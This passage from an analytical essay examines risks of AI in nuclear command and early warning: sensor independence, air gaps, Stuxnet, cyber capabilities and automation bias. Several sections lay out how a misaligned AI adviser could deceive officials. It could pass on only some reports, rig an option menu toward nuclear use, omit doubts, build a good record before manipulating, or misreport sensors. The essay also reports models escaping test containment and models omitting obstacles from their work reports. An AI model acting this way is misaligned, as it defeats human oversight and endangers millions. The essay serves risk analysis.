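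In the American system, Blair wrote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and positive signs from any two of them were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Counting intentions made some sense, because high tension does make an attack more likely. But it meant that a crisis could take the place of the second sensor, so a deceiver who waited for a crisis would have needed to corrupt only the satellites or only the radars.

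Officers could also allow for forgery in the calculation. Suppose they put the chance of a real attack at 1 per cent and the chance that someone has forged both sensors' reports at 0.1 per cent. If both sensors would report missiles either way, an attack is ten times likelier than a forgery, so the probability of an attack is 91 per cent rather than the 99.99 per cent in the table. If a forgery were as likely as an attack, the probability would be 50 per cent. Only a source outside the forger's reach could raise these figures, because a good forger would also fake any further agreement between the two sensors.

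### Where independence can be lost

Satellite and radar data are collected separately, but they must be combined before a president receives a single account of what is happening. In the system Hayes describes, a communications processor receives the sensor reports and sends out the combined result. The 46-cent chip that failed in 1980 was in equipment with a similar job, and the false numbers it produced did not come from either kind of sensor.

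Backup links do not solve this problem. The American system sends the same report over a fast link for everyday use and a slower one that might survive an attack, and the computer discards the duplicate. The second link protects against losing the message, but it repeats any error in the first copy. Such redundancy mainly serves positive control, while catching errors requires a source that could produce a different report.

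The same satellites support a separate system that warns American forces abroad of short-range missiles. According to Hayes, commanders of those forces accept more false reports in exchange for speed, whereas the system that warns the president is supposed to be almost free of errors. A fault in the satellites or their control station could affect both systems. Operators of the regional system normally have to take two actions to release a report, but in a crisis a site commander may reduce this to one. This saves a moment but removes a check on the operator when a false report would be easiest to believe.

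Software that merges the sensors' data, a process called fusion, can weaken their independence further. Fusion can cancel out random errors in one sensor, keep working if another fails, and recognise a missile sooner. But Richter and Tom point out that it can also make it harder to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor. An officer who sees "missile, 98 per cent" cannot tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected one or whether the software gave the satellite data so much weight that it discounted an empty radar screen.

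An AI model that reads both feeds could be a common cause of errors in both. If it had learned to mistake some unusual event for a missile, it might make that mistake with both sets of data, even if both sensors were working correctly. A misaligned model could misreport both feeds without tampering with either sensor.

Giving each sensor its own model would help, but the models might still share errors. Falcone and colleagues note that real missile attacks are too rare to provide enough training data, so developers would have to use simulations based on intelligence about other countries' weapons. A model trained too heavily on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one, and a second model trained on the same simulations could make the same mistake.

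### Certifying large satellite networks

The United States certifies a satellite system before relying on it for nuclear warning. Hays describes this as a formal process to ensure that the system will work exactly as intended, without adding any error, ambiguity or vulnerability, even under attack. The detailed rules are secret. The main infrared warning satellites, the satellites that carry nuclear orders and the sensors that detect nuclear explosions have all passed certification.

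Certification was developed for closed systems, in which one organisation could examine every part from the satellite to the screen. The Pentagon is now moving towards networks of many smaller satellites in several orbits, some of them commercial. Such a network would be much harder for an enemy to destroy than the large warning satellites, which General John Hyten called "big, fat, juicy targets" when he headed Strategic Command.

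Hays worries that the military is deploying these networks faster than anyone is working out how to certify them. Some may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified for it. He asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from many such sensors when a report from the certified satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. He also asks how anyone could guarantee that the whole system is safe if AI helps to combine the data or direct the sensors. These questions may not have good answers, because a certificate applies to the system that inspectors tested, and a network changes whenever its operators add satellites or retrain a model.

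More satellites would improve warning in some ways. The Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983 was caused by sunlight at a particular angle between the Sun, the clouds and the sensor, so a second satellite in a different position might not have produced it. But a hundred infrared satellites are still one kind of sensor, and if they all run the same software, one bad update could affect them all. Officers could then receive a hundred reports of an attack that together provided little more evidence than a single report.

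### Would AI make warning better or worse?

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to catch errors that people miss. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspicious heat source with those of known missiles, or look for patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting faults this way might have shortened the alarms of June 1980. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might overlook.

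The other expected benefit is time. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that an advanced model might combine incoming information faster, and perhaps more accurately, than people can, and that even a few minutes would matter a great deal to a president. Hays agrees that clearer data could allow a longer conference with more people. Both benefits would reduce the danger of a false alarm, so a government that refused to use AI in its warning systems would be taking a risk too.

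AI that removes most false alarms from each sensor could still make joint false alarms more frequent if it sometimes misreads both feeds at once. If AI removed nine in ten false alarms from the two sensors that each produce ten a year, chance overlaps would fall a hundredfold, to one in about 26,000 years. But if one model read both feeds and wrongly reported an attack on both once in fifty years, it would add 0.02 joint alarms a year, about five times the rate before anyone installed AI.

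The result changes if the sensors already share causes of error. In the example with a 1 per cent common cause, there were about 0.1 joint false alarms a year. If AI removed nine in ten of those, the rate would fall to 0.01. Adding the 0.02 a year caused by the model itself would give 0.03, less than a third of the original rate. So the less independent the present sensors are, the stronger the case for AI and the less harm a badly designed AI system would do.

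Nobody could easily confirm that a model makes such a mistake only once in fifty years. Falcone and colleagues observe that a warning system that always reports no attack will be right almost all the time, because attacks almost never happen. Years of correct reports would therefore not test whether the model can recognize an attack. Crews might also lose the ability to check the model's reports. In the fictional scenario that opens Falcone and colleagues' article, a sergeant used to compare each alarm with the raw sensor data, but the new software no longer lets him see that data.

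Hays worries that a system built to react faster may skip checking the first report against other sensors, and he compares this with the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He ranks automated threat assessment by opaque models among the most dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command, and routine monitoring of the sensors' condition among the least dangerous. That ranking makes sense for a tool that only makes mistakes, but a misaligned AI assigned to find broken sensors could do serious harm by declaring a working radar faulty when its empty screen was the only evidence against an attack.

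Vaddi thinks scholars may have focused too much on new cyber weaknesses, given how limited the use of AI in nuclear decisions still is. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) also reports that nuclear operations are a lower priority for now than the Pentagon's other uses of AI, although some work continues. The military can therefore still choose how to build AI into its warning systems. It could have a different developer's model analyze each sensor's data, and keep the two results apart until an officer has seen both. Richter and Tom would regard separate algorithms like these as a sign that China had adopted dual phenomenology. Keeping the analyses separate would lose some of the speed and accuracy of full fusion. Even separate models could share a blind spot, so at least one sensor's data would have to reach someone who can interpret it without AI.

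## Air gaps and intrusion into command networks

Separate sensors offer little protection if an intruder can reach the computers that combine their data. The usual reply is that intruders can't reach those computers because nuclear systems have no connection to the internet. This reply also supports premise 2 of the reassurance, that no AI can reach the systems that carry a launch order. Its strength depends on what "no connection" means and which systems have none.

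### What an air gap stops

An air gap means that no cable or radio link connects a system to outside networks, so data crosses only if somebody carries it, for instance on a memory stick. People often use the term loosely for protections that leave a connection in place, such as encryption and firewalls. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, but the scrambled data still travels over a link. A firewall blocks traffic that breaks a set of rules, so it fails if the rules are wrong or its software has a flaw.

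A one-way link, or data diode, comes closer to an air gap. It is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A command post that uses one to send data out can report its condition without accepting anything from outside. A warning centre needs a link that carries data inward, because it has to receive radar reports. That link would stop an intruder from getting secrets out, but it would let in a false radar report as easily as a true one.

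A real air gap blocks every attack that depends on a live connection. An AI in a company's data centre could not search an isolated network for weaknesses, try passwords on it or correct its mistakes as it went. It would have to get a program inside that worked without help, and it might never learn what the program had done. The AI could not easily copy itself onto the network either, because the strongest models run on racks of specialised chips and much nuclear command equipment is decades old. The program that crossed the gap would probably be small and fixed, with little of the AI's ability to adapt.

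### What has to cross the gap

A completely isolated nuclear force would be useless, because it could neither learn of an attack nor receive an order. Warning centres need reports from satellites and radars thousands of miles away. Planners send new target data to missiles and submarines, and bomber crews need weather forecasts. Engineers install software updates to fix faults, including security faults, so refusing all updates would also be risky.

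Spare parts also have to cross the air gap. Someone at the factory could have altered a replacement circuit board, and a visual inspection would not reveal changes inside a modern chip. Hays lists supply chains among the security problems that older analogue equipment either did not have or had in a different form. Technicians can also expose an isolated computer when they plug in a laptop for a few minutes to find a fault, because the laptop may carry something it picked up from earlier connections.

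The claim that NC3 is isolated can also be true of only some parts of it. The computers in a missile silo might have no outside connection, while the analysts who brief the head of Strategic Command work on a network with several outside connections.

### Stuxnet, the 2008 infection and the missing missiles

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on it spread undetected through both classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed the incident in a 2010 Foreign Affairs article, *Defending a New Domain*. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of American military computers up to that time. He wrote that the program was poised to deliver operational plans to an adversary, but did not say that it had delivered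 any. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year.

The military kept its classified networks separate from the internet, but staff still had to move files between the two and used flash drives because they were convenient. The infection reached the classified networks by the same route.

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, physically damaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. Someone carried it in, probably on a flash drive or a contractor's computer. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some of them broke. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither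 government has acknowledged making it.

Stuxnet is the best public evidence that an intruder can cross an air gap and deceive the people on the other side. But it took two wealthy states several years and detailed knowledge of the equipment at the Iranian enrichment plant it targeted. The New York Times reported in 2011 that its makers had tested it in Israel on the same type of centrifuge. Even so, it spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant, which led to its discovery.

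The third case was an equipment fault, not an intrusion. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact for nearly an hour with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force at the time. The underground launch centres take turns communicating with the missiles over shared lines. A badly seated circuit card put one centre's computer out of step with the rest, and its signals interfered with theirs. The Air Force sent security teams to inspect the silos and said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles.

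Blair, the former launch officer cited above, described the outage and its aftermath in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, a 2017 New York Times article. During the outage, he wrote, the crews could not have told whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles. The Air Force soon found the faulty card, but President Obama told investigators to keep looking for similar weaknesses. According to officials who took part, the investigators found that hackers could have used internet connections at the silos to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks.

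If those officials were right, part of the American missile force had a connection despite the usual assurance that none exists, and nobody had noticed it until a loose card prompted a search. Exploiting it would have disabled missiles rather than launched them. However, the account comes from unnamed officials through one author, and the Air Force has published no details that would confirm it.

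### Four kinds of harm

An intruder in a command network might forge an order, block one, send false reports about the condition of the forces, or send a false warning. Different safeguards work against each.

| Harm | Main safeguards | What an intruder might still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order | Sealed authentication codes, unlock codes that only command centres hold, the two-person rule | Very little without the codes |
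| Blocked order | Several radio, cable and satellite channels, airborne command posts | A delay, which matters most in the first minutes |
| False status reports | Separate monitoring channels, phone calls, inspections on the spot | Confusion until somebody has checked in person |
| False warning | Two kinds of sensor, direct feeds to several command posts, phone calls between them | A convincing attack, if the intruder reaches the point where the data come together |

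Only a forged order could cause a launch without deceiving the president. The codes are a stronger obstacle to forgery than the air gap, because an order without them would be rejected wherever it entered the network. But the isolation of launch communications has also failed. Blair wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a firewall weakness that could have let outside hackers control a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not act on an unexpected launch order until a second source confirmed it.

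The Navy's remedy also makes a real order easier to stop. Suppose a submarine can receive orders over four channels, an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of blocking each channel, and an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of getting a forged order accepted on each. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that success on one channel does not help with another.

| Rule | Chance that a real order fails | Chance that a forgery succeeds |
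|---|---|---|
| Act on one channel | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% | 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% |
| Act only if two channels agree | 0.37% | 0.06% |

Requiring a second channel makes a forgery about 65 times less likely to succeed, but it also makes a real order 37 times more likely to fail. That may well be a good trade for a submarine, which can wait for confirmation, but it is a worse one for a silo crew with a few minutes left. If the intruder had stolen the authentication codes, forgeries on different channels would no longer succeed or fail independently, because the same codes would pass on every channel.

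Blocking an order in the middle of an attack would probably make nuclear war less likely, at least for a while. But leaders who fear losing contact with their forces have a reason to launch early, or to authorize lower-ranking officers to fire if communications fail. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system out of a similar fear.

False status reports get less attention than forged orders, although Stuxnet relied on them. A commander whose screens showed missiles going offline one after another might conclude that an enemy was disarming the country before a strike. In 2010, launch crews actually lost contact with their missiles, but it happened on a quiet Saturday and security teams had time to drive out to the silos. During a crisis, the crews and their commanders could have taken the same blank screens as a sign of attack.

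### What official audits found

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined American military networks in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The board could not be confident that critical systems would keep working if a sophisticated opponent attacked them. In exercises, the military's own test teams had disrupted American forces fairly easily with tools downloaded from the internet.

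The board sorted attackers into six tiers, from those at the bottom who use other people's tools against known flaws to states at the top that spend years and billions of dollars creating new flaws, for instance by tampering with equipment before the buyer receives it. The board urged the Pentagon to find out whether the nuclear deterrent would survive an attack from the top two tiers, and to make protecting the deterrent its first priority. This request suggests that no one had yet assured the board that the deterrent would survive.

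*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly all the major weapon systems the Pentagon tested during development between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could endanger their missions. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. When testers forced one system to restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes.

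GAO concluded that the known flaws were probably a small part of the total, because the test teams had worked under limits on time and methods that a hostile state would not face, and the Pentagon had not tested every system. Officials in charge of the weapons told GAO that their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic. On one weapon, the defences kept out remote users but not insiders. GAO also warned that an intruder could reach an air-gapped system through a USB device or a compact disc.

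GAO did not name the weapons in its examples, for reasons of secrecy, so the audit does not show how secure nuclear command is. Nuclear systems go through stricter checks than most, including certification of warning satellites, and may well be better protected. But the officials who misjudged the security of their own weapons were also confident, so confidence alone should carry less weight.

### Replacing old equipment

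People worried about intruders in nuclear networks before the public internet existed. Hays recounts that President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into NORAD's computer by telephone, and then asked his advisers pointed questions about such weaknesses. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff looked into the question for a week and answered that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

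Some of the equipment from that period lasted for decades, and its age gave it some protection. Until 2019, a system that sent messages to American nuclear forces ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The officer in charge told the defence website C4ISRNET that nobody could hack something without an internet address. Kehler, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2013 that much of the nuclear network consisted of old, hard-wired lines between two points, which made an outside attack very difficult.

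Relying on old equipment for security has other drawbacks. Spare parts run out, the engineers who understand the machines retire, and components fail, as the card in Wyoming did. A modern system can record who has used it, check that its own software is unaltered and let engineers fix flaws quickly.

But digital replacements give intruders more ways to get in. A hard-wired telephone line does one thing, whereas a modern network switch may contain millions of lines of code, much of it written by outside suppliers for other customers. Hays expects the change to make the system faster and more resilient, but also to create new weaknesses in cyberspace and radio communications. He also warns that the Pentagon has divided responsibility for the work among too many organisations. The new system could be safer than the old one if its designers keep it simple and separate from other military networks,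 but the military is under pressure to connect them because much of the benefit of going digital comes from sharing data.

### What AI can now do to computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. That year it also tested the first model able to complete some tasks that normally require more than ten years of human experience. Those figures are now a year old, and METR's time horizons for software work, which uses many of the same skills, have since grown much faster.

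Companies have since sharply raised their own assessments of their models' cyber abilities. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company's 2025 safety framework defined that level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. An intruder into nuclear command would also face well-defended systems, although few well-defended systems have an air gap.

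Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also notes that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software on its own. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure. Some signatories sell security products and so benefit from the alarm, but they are also best placed to know what the models can do.

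Criminals and spies have already used such skills outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attempts succeeded in a few cases. The AI also sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work, and in some networks a single failed attempt to use one might alert the defenders.

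Recent models have sometimes escaped test environments their developers believed secure. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. This was the company's second pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that security upgrades made after an earlier incident had proved insufficient. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the earlier incident had shown isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models.

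An enclosure of this kind is usually a set of software barriers on computers that still have some outside connection, so its failure does not show that an AI can cross a real air gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company's frontier training now runs with no live internet access, a remedy that supports the case for physical separation. The incident is more relevant to networks that their owners describe as isolated but that are only filtered. OpenAI's engineers misjudged their barriers even though they knew they were trying to contain a capable AI, whereas military engineers who built theirs ten years ago were preparing for human hackers.

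### The December cryptography announcement

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online. The flaws are in the mathematics, so fixing one program would not remove them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers as well as conventional ones. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how practical an attack would be.

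Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He said exploiting it would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure people with bank accounts, but it is less reassuring for nuclear command, which is part of that domain.

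The US National Security Agency issued a more urgent warning on 2 December, telling the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to the post-quantum standards immediately (NSA, 2026). By law, such systems include those used for the command and control of military forces, which would cover NC3, though the agency's notice does not mention nuclear weapons. The agency singled out firmware signatures as a particular difficulty. Firmware is the basic software inside a device, and the signature is a mathematical proof that an update came from the manufacturer. Some devices have the method for checking signatures built in, so their owners may be unable to change it and may have to replace the hardware.

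Firmware signatures matter even for equipment behind an air gap. Engineers who carry an update across by hand rely partly on its signature to check that nobody has altered it. If an AI could forge that signature, the engineers might carry in an altered update while following every rule. Nobody has said publicly that the December findings make such a forgery possible.

The findings are probably less useful for forging a launch order, because the order's secret codes do not depend on a mathematical problem that an intruder could solve to calculate them. The links that carry warning data and status reports may be more exposed, because they have to protect a constant flow of data between computers. The algorithms that protect these links are secret.

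### Why an attack on a command network would be hard to get right

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, doubt that AI will let one state disarm another (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours interview, 2026). They accept that command networks probably have flaws a state could exploit, and consider cyberattack perhaps the most plausible way to stop a country from retaliating. But they argue that nobody can test such an attack on the real network without risking an accidental nuclear war. The attacker would therefore have to rely entirely on an untested plan, against a country that might have backup systems designed to retaliate even if its network failed.

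Secrecy makes it even harder to prepare for an attack that can't be rehearsed. The makers of Stuxnet could get the same centrifuges as Iran, but an intruder into a nuclear network would have to reconstruct much of the system from fragments of information, and the manuals for some of its older machines may exist only on paper. Submarines, silos and bombers also use different equipment and procedures, and Russian systems are different again, so what an intruder learned in one network might be useless in another.

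Rehearsal can greatly raise an attack's chance of success. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of working the first time, the whole attack works about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If practice raises each step to 95 per cent, the whole attack works about 60 per cent of the time. The unrehearsed attack has roughly the same odds as the one-in-ten attempt to start a war in the invented example given earlier, which were too low to make the attempt worthwhile even for an AI facing shutdown.

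A capable AI model might narrow this difference by building simulations of a target from stolen documents and practising on those, although errors in the documents would carry over into the simulations. Defenders can use AI too, and they have a great advantage because they can examine the real system. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments review their nuclear systems for flaws that AI could exploit.

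Their argument is strongest for a state that wants to disarm an enemy. Such a state needs to be nearly certain of success, because even if only 5 per cent of a large arsenal survived, it could do the attacker terrible damage. An AI that wanted two countries to fight would need far less certainty, since even a clumsy intrusion might be enough if officers blamed a rival for it. The fear of accidental war that stops a state from testing its methods would not restrain such an AI, though the fear of being discovered and shut down might.

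### How much of the isolation premise survives

Premise 2 is strongest for the final links to the weapons. An outside AI probably cannot direct an American launch system through a live connection, and without the codes it almost certainly cannot send an order that crews would accept. The codes and the people who check them do more to prevent this than the air gap does. Much less is publicly known about the systems of other countries, some of which may have weaker locks and fewer auditors.

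The premise is weaker for blocked orders and false status reports. The 2008 infection and Stuxnet show that a program can enter an isolated network, and the weaknesses Blair described suggest that American nuclear forces have not always been completely isolated. The premise offers little support for warning data, because that data has to come in from outside constantly.

An air gap also gives no protection against an AI that the armed forces have installed behind it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic had already supplied models for use on classified networks. Nobody has reported such a model inside a launch system. But if an analyst on a classified network asks one to summarise the night's intelligence, the model could influence a nuclear decision through its summary, without any intrusion.

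## Relying on AI advice in a nuclear crisis

An analyst who asks a model to summarise the night's intelligence usually has no time to read every report, so they have to trust the summary to some extent. That trust may well be deserved, but it is dangerous if the model is less accurate than the analyst believes or has aims of its own.

### Automation bias, justified trust and manipulation

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to faults in the automatic identification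 system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

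Trust in a machine is justified when people rely on it about as much as its accuracy warrants. If a model judges radar tracks correctly 99 times in 100 and an officer 90 times in 100, the officer is right to rely on the model. This isn't automation bias, even when the model turns out to be wrong.

A manipulative adviser chooses what to tell people so that they make a decision they would not have made with the full facts. This can work even on people whose trust is reasonable. The main reason to trust an adviser is a good record, and a misaligned AI could earn one by giving honest advice until a decision arose that affected its aims. A good record can also make people careless. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

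### Where AI already helps to prepare decisions

US Strategic Command has told Congress that AI helps its staff to interpret data, but far more is publicly known about the use of AI in conventional operations. The best-known American system is Maven, which uses image recognition and data from many sources to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people in one Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Israel and Ukraine have used similar systems, though most military software of this kind is still in development.

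American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war, according to Singer's article in AI Frontiers. That is about one every four minutes. No senior commander could have examined the evidence for each target, so commanders had to rely on their staff and the software.

Although none of this was nuclear planning, leaders in a war between nuclear-armed states would learn from similar systems how many aircraft they had lost, what the enemy was moving and whether their army was about to collapse. Any of these could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. Agahi adds that an AI may be good at detecting a missile launch but lack the political context to judge whether the launch is a real threat.

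### Steering without a false sentence

An AI adviser with hidden aims could steer a decision without lying, by choosing which reports to pass on, which options to list and which doubts to mention.

Suppose ten independent intelligence reports arrive in one night. Five would each double the odds that a rival is about to attack, such as a report that missile crews have had their leave cancelled. The other five would each halve those odds, such as a report that the rival's president has left for a planned holiday, so all ten together leave the odds unchanged. If the chance of an attack was 1 per cent beforehand and the AI passes only the five alarming reports to an official, the odds rise 32-fold and the official would calculate a chance of about 24 per cent. All five reports are genuine, and the official's only mistake would be to assume that there were no others.

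The AI could do something similar with options. In a hypothetical crisis, a rival has moved missiles out of their shelters, and a satellite has briefly detected heat near one of them. The president has time to consider three responses.

| Place on the list | Menu from an adviser trying to help | Menu from an adviser that wants nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Phone the rival's leader and wait for more satellite data | Take no action |
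| Middle | Strike the missile base with conventional weapons | Strike the missile base with one small nuclear weapon |
| Strongest | Strike the missile base with one small nuclear weapon | Strike all the rival's missile bases with nuclear weapons |

People often prefer the middle of three options because it looks moderate, which psychologists call the compromise effect. Suppose presidents chose the middle option 60 per cent of the time, the mildest 30 per cent and the strongest 10 per cent. The first menu, where only the strongest option is nuclear, would lead to nuclear use 10 per cent of the time, and the second, where the middle option is nuclear too, would lead to it 70 per cent of the time. A real president would probably be much more reluctant than this to choose a nuclear option just because it was in the middle. But even if 80 per cent of presidents chose to take no action and the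 rest split evenly between the other two options, the second menu would double the chance of nuclear use, from 10 to 20 per cent. Both menus could describe every option accurately. An AI could also try to prevent a nuclear war by leaving every nuclear option off the menu.

Omitted doubts are harder to notice than false statements. The statement "No radar has contradicted the satellite" is true even if the only radar facing that way is closed for repairs. A human adviser who knew about the repairs and said only this would be deceiving the president, but someone checking the statement against the records would find nothing false.

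OpenAI found in November 2026 that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles in two tests, which is evidence that current models sometimes omit this kind of information. Someone reading a report that did not mention a missing file, for instance, would think the work was complete. The tests don't show why the models left the obstacles out, and a model could learn to do so because its training rewarded work that looked finished. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in its coding agent greatly reduced the omissions, which is more consistent with a bad habit than with a hidden plan.

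Steering a president this way would still be difficult. Military planners prepare the nuclear options in the black book long before a crisis, and the president can ask for one that isn't there. An adviser from another agency might mention the radar repairs. The AI would probably have more influence earlier in a crisis, when staff are drawing up conventional and diplomatic responses without a standard list to work from. Singer notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas proposed, so something the AI left out early on could still affect decisions hours later.

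### How readily people follow a machine

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, and then usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still in training, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

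In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers after 23 per cent of the advice they received. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent among people with a little knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure overall reliance on advice, only part of which was automation bias.

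The later study by Kahn and colleagues measured the bias more directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the picture was clear enough to show that the AI was wrong, members of the public still followed the AI an estimated 18 per cent of the time and cadets 8 per cent. This suggests that military training may help, although the surveys were three years apart and the cadets had not yet commanded anyone.

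Both groups were far more likely to reject good advice. In about 45 per cent of the trials in which the AI contradicted their first answer, they kept that answer even though the AI was right. This supports Singer's view that people will not simply obey a machine. He also cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". In a nuclear crisis, rejecting the AI's advice would be useful if it wrongly recommended a launch, but dangerous if it correctly identified a warning as false.

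An undergraduate thesis summarized on the Effective Altruism Forum comes much closer to a nuclear decision. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao presented 113 people with five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, participants saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, though Tao had written it for the experiment.

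The first four crises let people learn how far to trust the AI. It was reliable in all four for one group and made one obvious mistake for another. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
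| AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

After four good experiences with the AI, people were more than three times as likely to start a nuclear war on its advice, despite contrary evidence they could see for themselves. One bad experience removed the effect. Tao therefore recommends showing operators serious AI failures during training.

The study was small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the large effect probably comes from 11 launches in one group compared with three and four in the others. Most participants said they had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have trusted any adviser with a good record, human or machine. Real leaders would have more at stake, but also more stress and perhaps years of good experience with the system. Tao thinks the effect in a real crisis could be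 larger or smaller.

Training on failures would also help less against an AI that steers officials by leaving out information. Tao's participants could see all 25 indicators, so a suspicious person could check the AI against them. An official who received only five of ten reports could scrutinize those five closely and still not learn about the others.

### Models that played leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, is the source of a much-quoted statistic about AI and nuclear war. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and at the same time chose what they would really do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models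 played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

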